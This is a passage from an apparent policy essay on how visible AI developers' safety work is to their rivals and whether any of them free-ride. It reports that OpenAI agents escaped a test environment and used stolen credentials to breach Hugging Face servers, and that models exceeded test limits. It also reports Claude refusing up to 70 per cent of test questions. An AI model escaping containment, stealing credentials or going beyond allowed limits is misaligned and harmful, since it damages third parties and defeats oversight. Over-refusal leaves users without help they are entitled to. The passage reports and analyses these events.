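| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F |

Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, meaning its preparations for AI that could escape human control. Companies may put more effort into what outsiders can see, but it is equally possible that existential safety is harder or that the experts set a higher standard for it.

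The experts had the same difficulty observing companies' safety work from outside as a rival would. For example, they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which might mean that the company has no such team or that it has not disclosed one. They also warned that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct, which makes stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not cover the second half of the year.

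### What the law makes visible

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law to require safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report summarising those assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

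Other information goes only to officials. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. By default, they must also send the office, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, and from 2027 the office is to publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents. A rival may therefore learn that an incident occurred without learning which developer was involved or what it was doing at the time.

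The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also has developers tell a regulator more than they tell the public. Signing it is voluntary, and lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most powerful models give the European AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and tell it about serious incidents. They have to publish only summaries of the framework and reports, without sensitive commercial information, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign the code, while xAI signed only this chapter.

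The chapter also tells companies to give the people who manage these risks adequate staff, money and computing power. This is the closest either set of rules comes to regulating safety effort directly. Companies do not have to publish the amounts, so although officials could ask about them, a rival would learn only that the company had promised to provide enough.

American and European rules have probably led AI companies to document more of their safety work. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

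### Accidents and unreleased models

The bad-news model assumes that everyone hears about a breakdown, and AI developers do hear about some. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a detailed report on the incident in late August. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that month that two outside testing partners had found cases in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits of a test.

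The Hugging Face attack had a victim outside OpenAI, so the company could not have counted on keeping it secret. A similar attack by an agent, confined to its developer's own network, might never become public. Rivals hear even less about failed safety methods, because a company has little to gain from publishing them. A developer may therefore spend months on an idea that another has already abandoned.

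Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing finished models misses much of the danger. Apollo points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before release. Developers use new models internally first, sometimes for months, and the risk also depends on how well they monitor that use. A rival that buys access to the released model cannot test how the model behaved before release or how well its developer monitored it.

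Restraint is just as hard to observe. Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. A rival would have to take Anthropic's word that the pause had happened, whatever its value as a precaution. Both firms in *Racing to Ruin* face this problem when one stops and the other learns of it too late.

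### What companies tell one another directly

Companies can also exchange information without publishing it. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's own models refused far less often and made more mistakes.

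Each company learned where its models were weak and something about how the other ran its tests, but neither could tell from the results even roughly how many people the other had working on safety.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, provides a more regular channel. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse the models, and worrying new capabilities. All the members benefit from this information and lose little by sharing it. The agreement does not cover budgets, staffing or most unfinished safety research, and some important competitors, including xAI and the Chinese developers, did not belong to the forum when its members signed.

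### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working within a company could see much more than these channels reveal. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In November Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and a slower pace of development generally.

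By then both companies had begun. The table combines their announcements with those of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Company | Size or length | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Assess the risks of its models and publish the results |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
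| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception |
| METR | OpenAI | Not announced | Look for misbehaviour in its largest training run of one kind |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not announced | Analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The companies keep some control over what outside evaluators publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the company may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can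 establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain such limits essential to the arrangement.

Critics think that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the evaluators' access is very narrow. Von Arx says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Anthropic makes the same point about standards in its announcement about Accenture. Mowshowitz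 agrees that OpenAI broke the promise, but still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

Others distrust the proposal itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead when it called for a slowdown. A leader may well lose less than its rivals from rules that slow everyone. That is a reason to examine the rules carefully, but it would not make an evaluator's findings less useful.

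The tasks in the table do not include counting safety staff or computing power. The evaluators will learn mostly about how models behave and how well the companies monitor them. But Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in 2023 could have determined whether the company delivered the 20 per cent, if that figure had been clearly defined. METR, which has agreements with both companies, might be able to compare their efforts on the same scale, if both let it publish the result. It is uncertain whether that would lead them to work harder, because it depends on how each responds to the other's effort.

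### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what one developer knows about another's safety work comes from people talking to each other. The rules for such conversations are uncertain, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

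The three disagreed. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. ABC News reports that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

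Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also deny leaking to the press. They argue that the company treated conduct that had been normal a month earlier as grounds for dismissal, which left their former colleagues unsure what was still allowed. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

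Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can breach a policy with good intentions. But the effect the researchers fear does not depend on who is right. If employees don't know what they may say, they are safest telling evaluators and colleagues at other companies less. Outsiders would then see less of the safety effort, even if the amount of effort stayed the same.

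### Whether this record shows free-riding

The record shows that developers' safety effort is largely hidden from their rivals, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone is free-riding. One test is how a developer responds when it learns that a rival is working harder on safety. A free-rider does less, whereas a developer under pressure from a race does more because it is now less likely to fall behind by doing so. A developer that thinks the danger is small does not change its effort.

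Companies' public behavior looks more like a race than like free-riding. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. A company that will be careful only if its rivals are careful too is afraid of falling behind, whereas a free-rider would be careful only if its rivals were not.

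The promises about evaluators fit the same pattern, since Altman made his in response to Anthropic's. But these acts are all visible, and companies may match them to protect their reputations while still free-riding on research that nobody sees.

The dispute over the 20 per cent doesn't show whether OpenAI was free-riding either. If Leike was right, the computing power presumably went to OpenAI's products and to making its models more capable. A company could make that choice even if it had no hope that a rival would solve the problem first, and neither side suggested that OpenAI was waiting for a rival to do so.

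The companies with the lowest grades are better candidates for free-riding. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI can read the safety research that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish, and seem to contribute little of their own. But there are simpler explanations for why some of them contribute little. The institute's experts say that Mistral's leaders play down the most serious risks and sometimes dismiss them, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba leave safety to government regulation. A smaller company may also lack the staff for safety research. Showing that these companies free-ride would require evidence that they rely on others' discoveries and would do more if those discoveries stopped.

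There is no clear evidence of procrastination. OpenAI took about nine weeks to turn Altman's promise into signed agreements, which is not unusual for a contract with four organisations about its most sensitive systems. No company has said that it put off safety research in the hope that a competitor would finish first, but a company would be unlikely to say so, and its silence is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't.

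Better evidence would require figures for each developer's safety effort over several years, perhaps from evaluators working at more than one company. Even these figures would be easy to misread, because an accident like the one at Hugging Face probably makes every developer work harder on safety at the same time, which could hide any free-riding between them. A more informative test would be whether a developer moves people off a particular safety problem after learning that a rival has taken it up. Moving them to a safety problem that nobody else is working on would be a sensible division of labour, but moving them to building more capable models would look more like free-riding.
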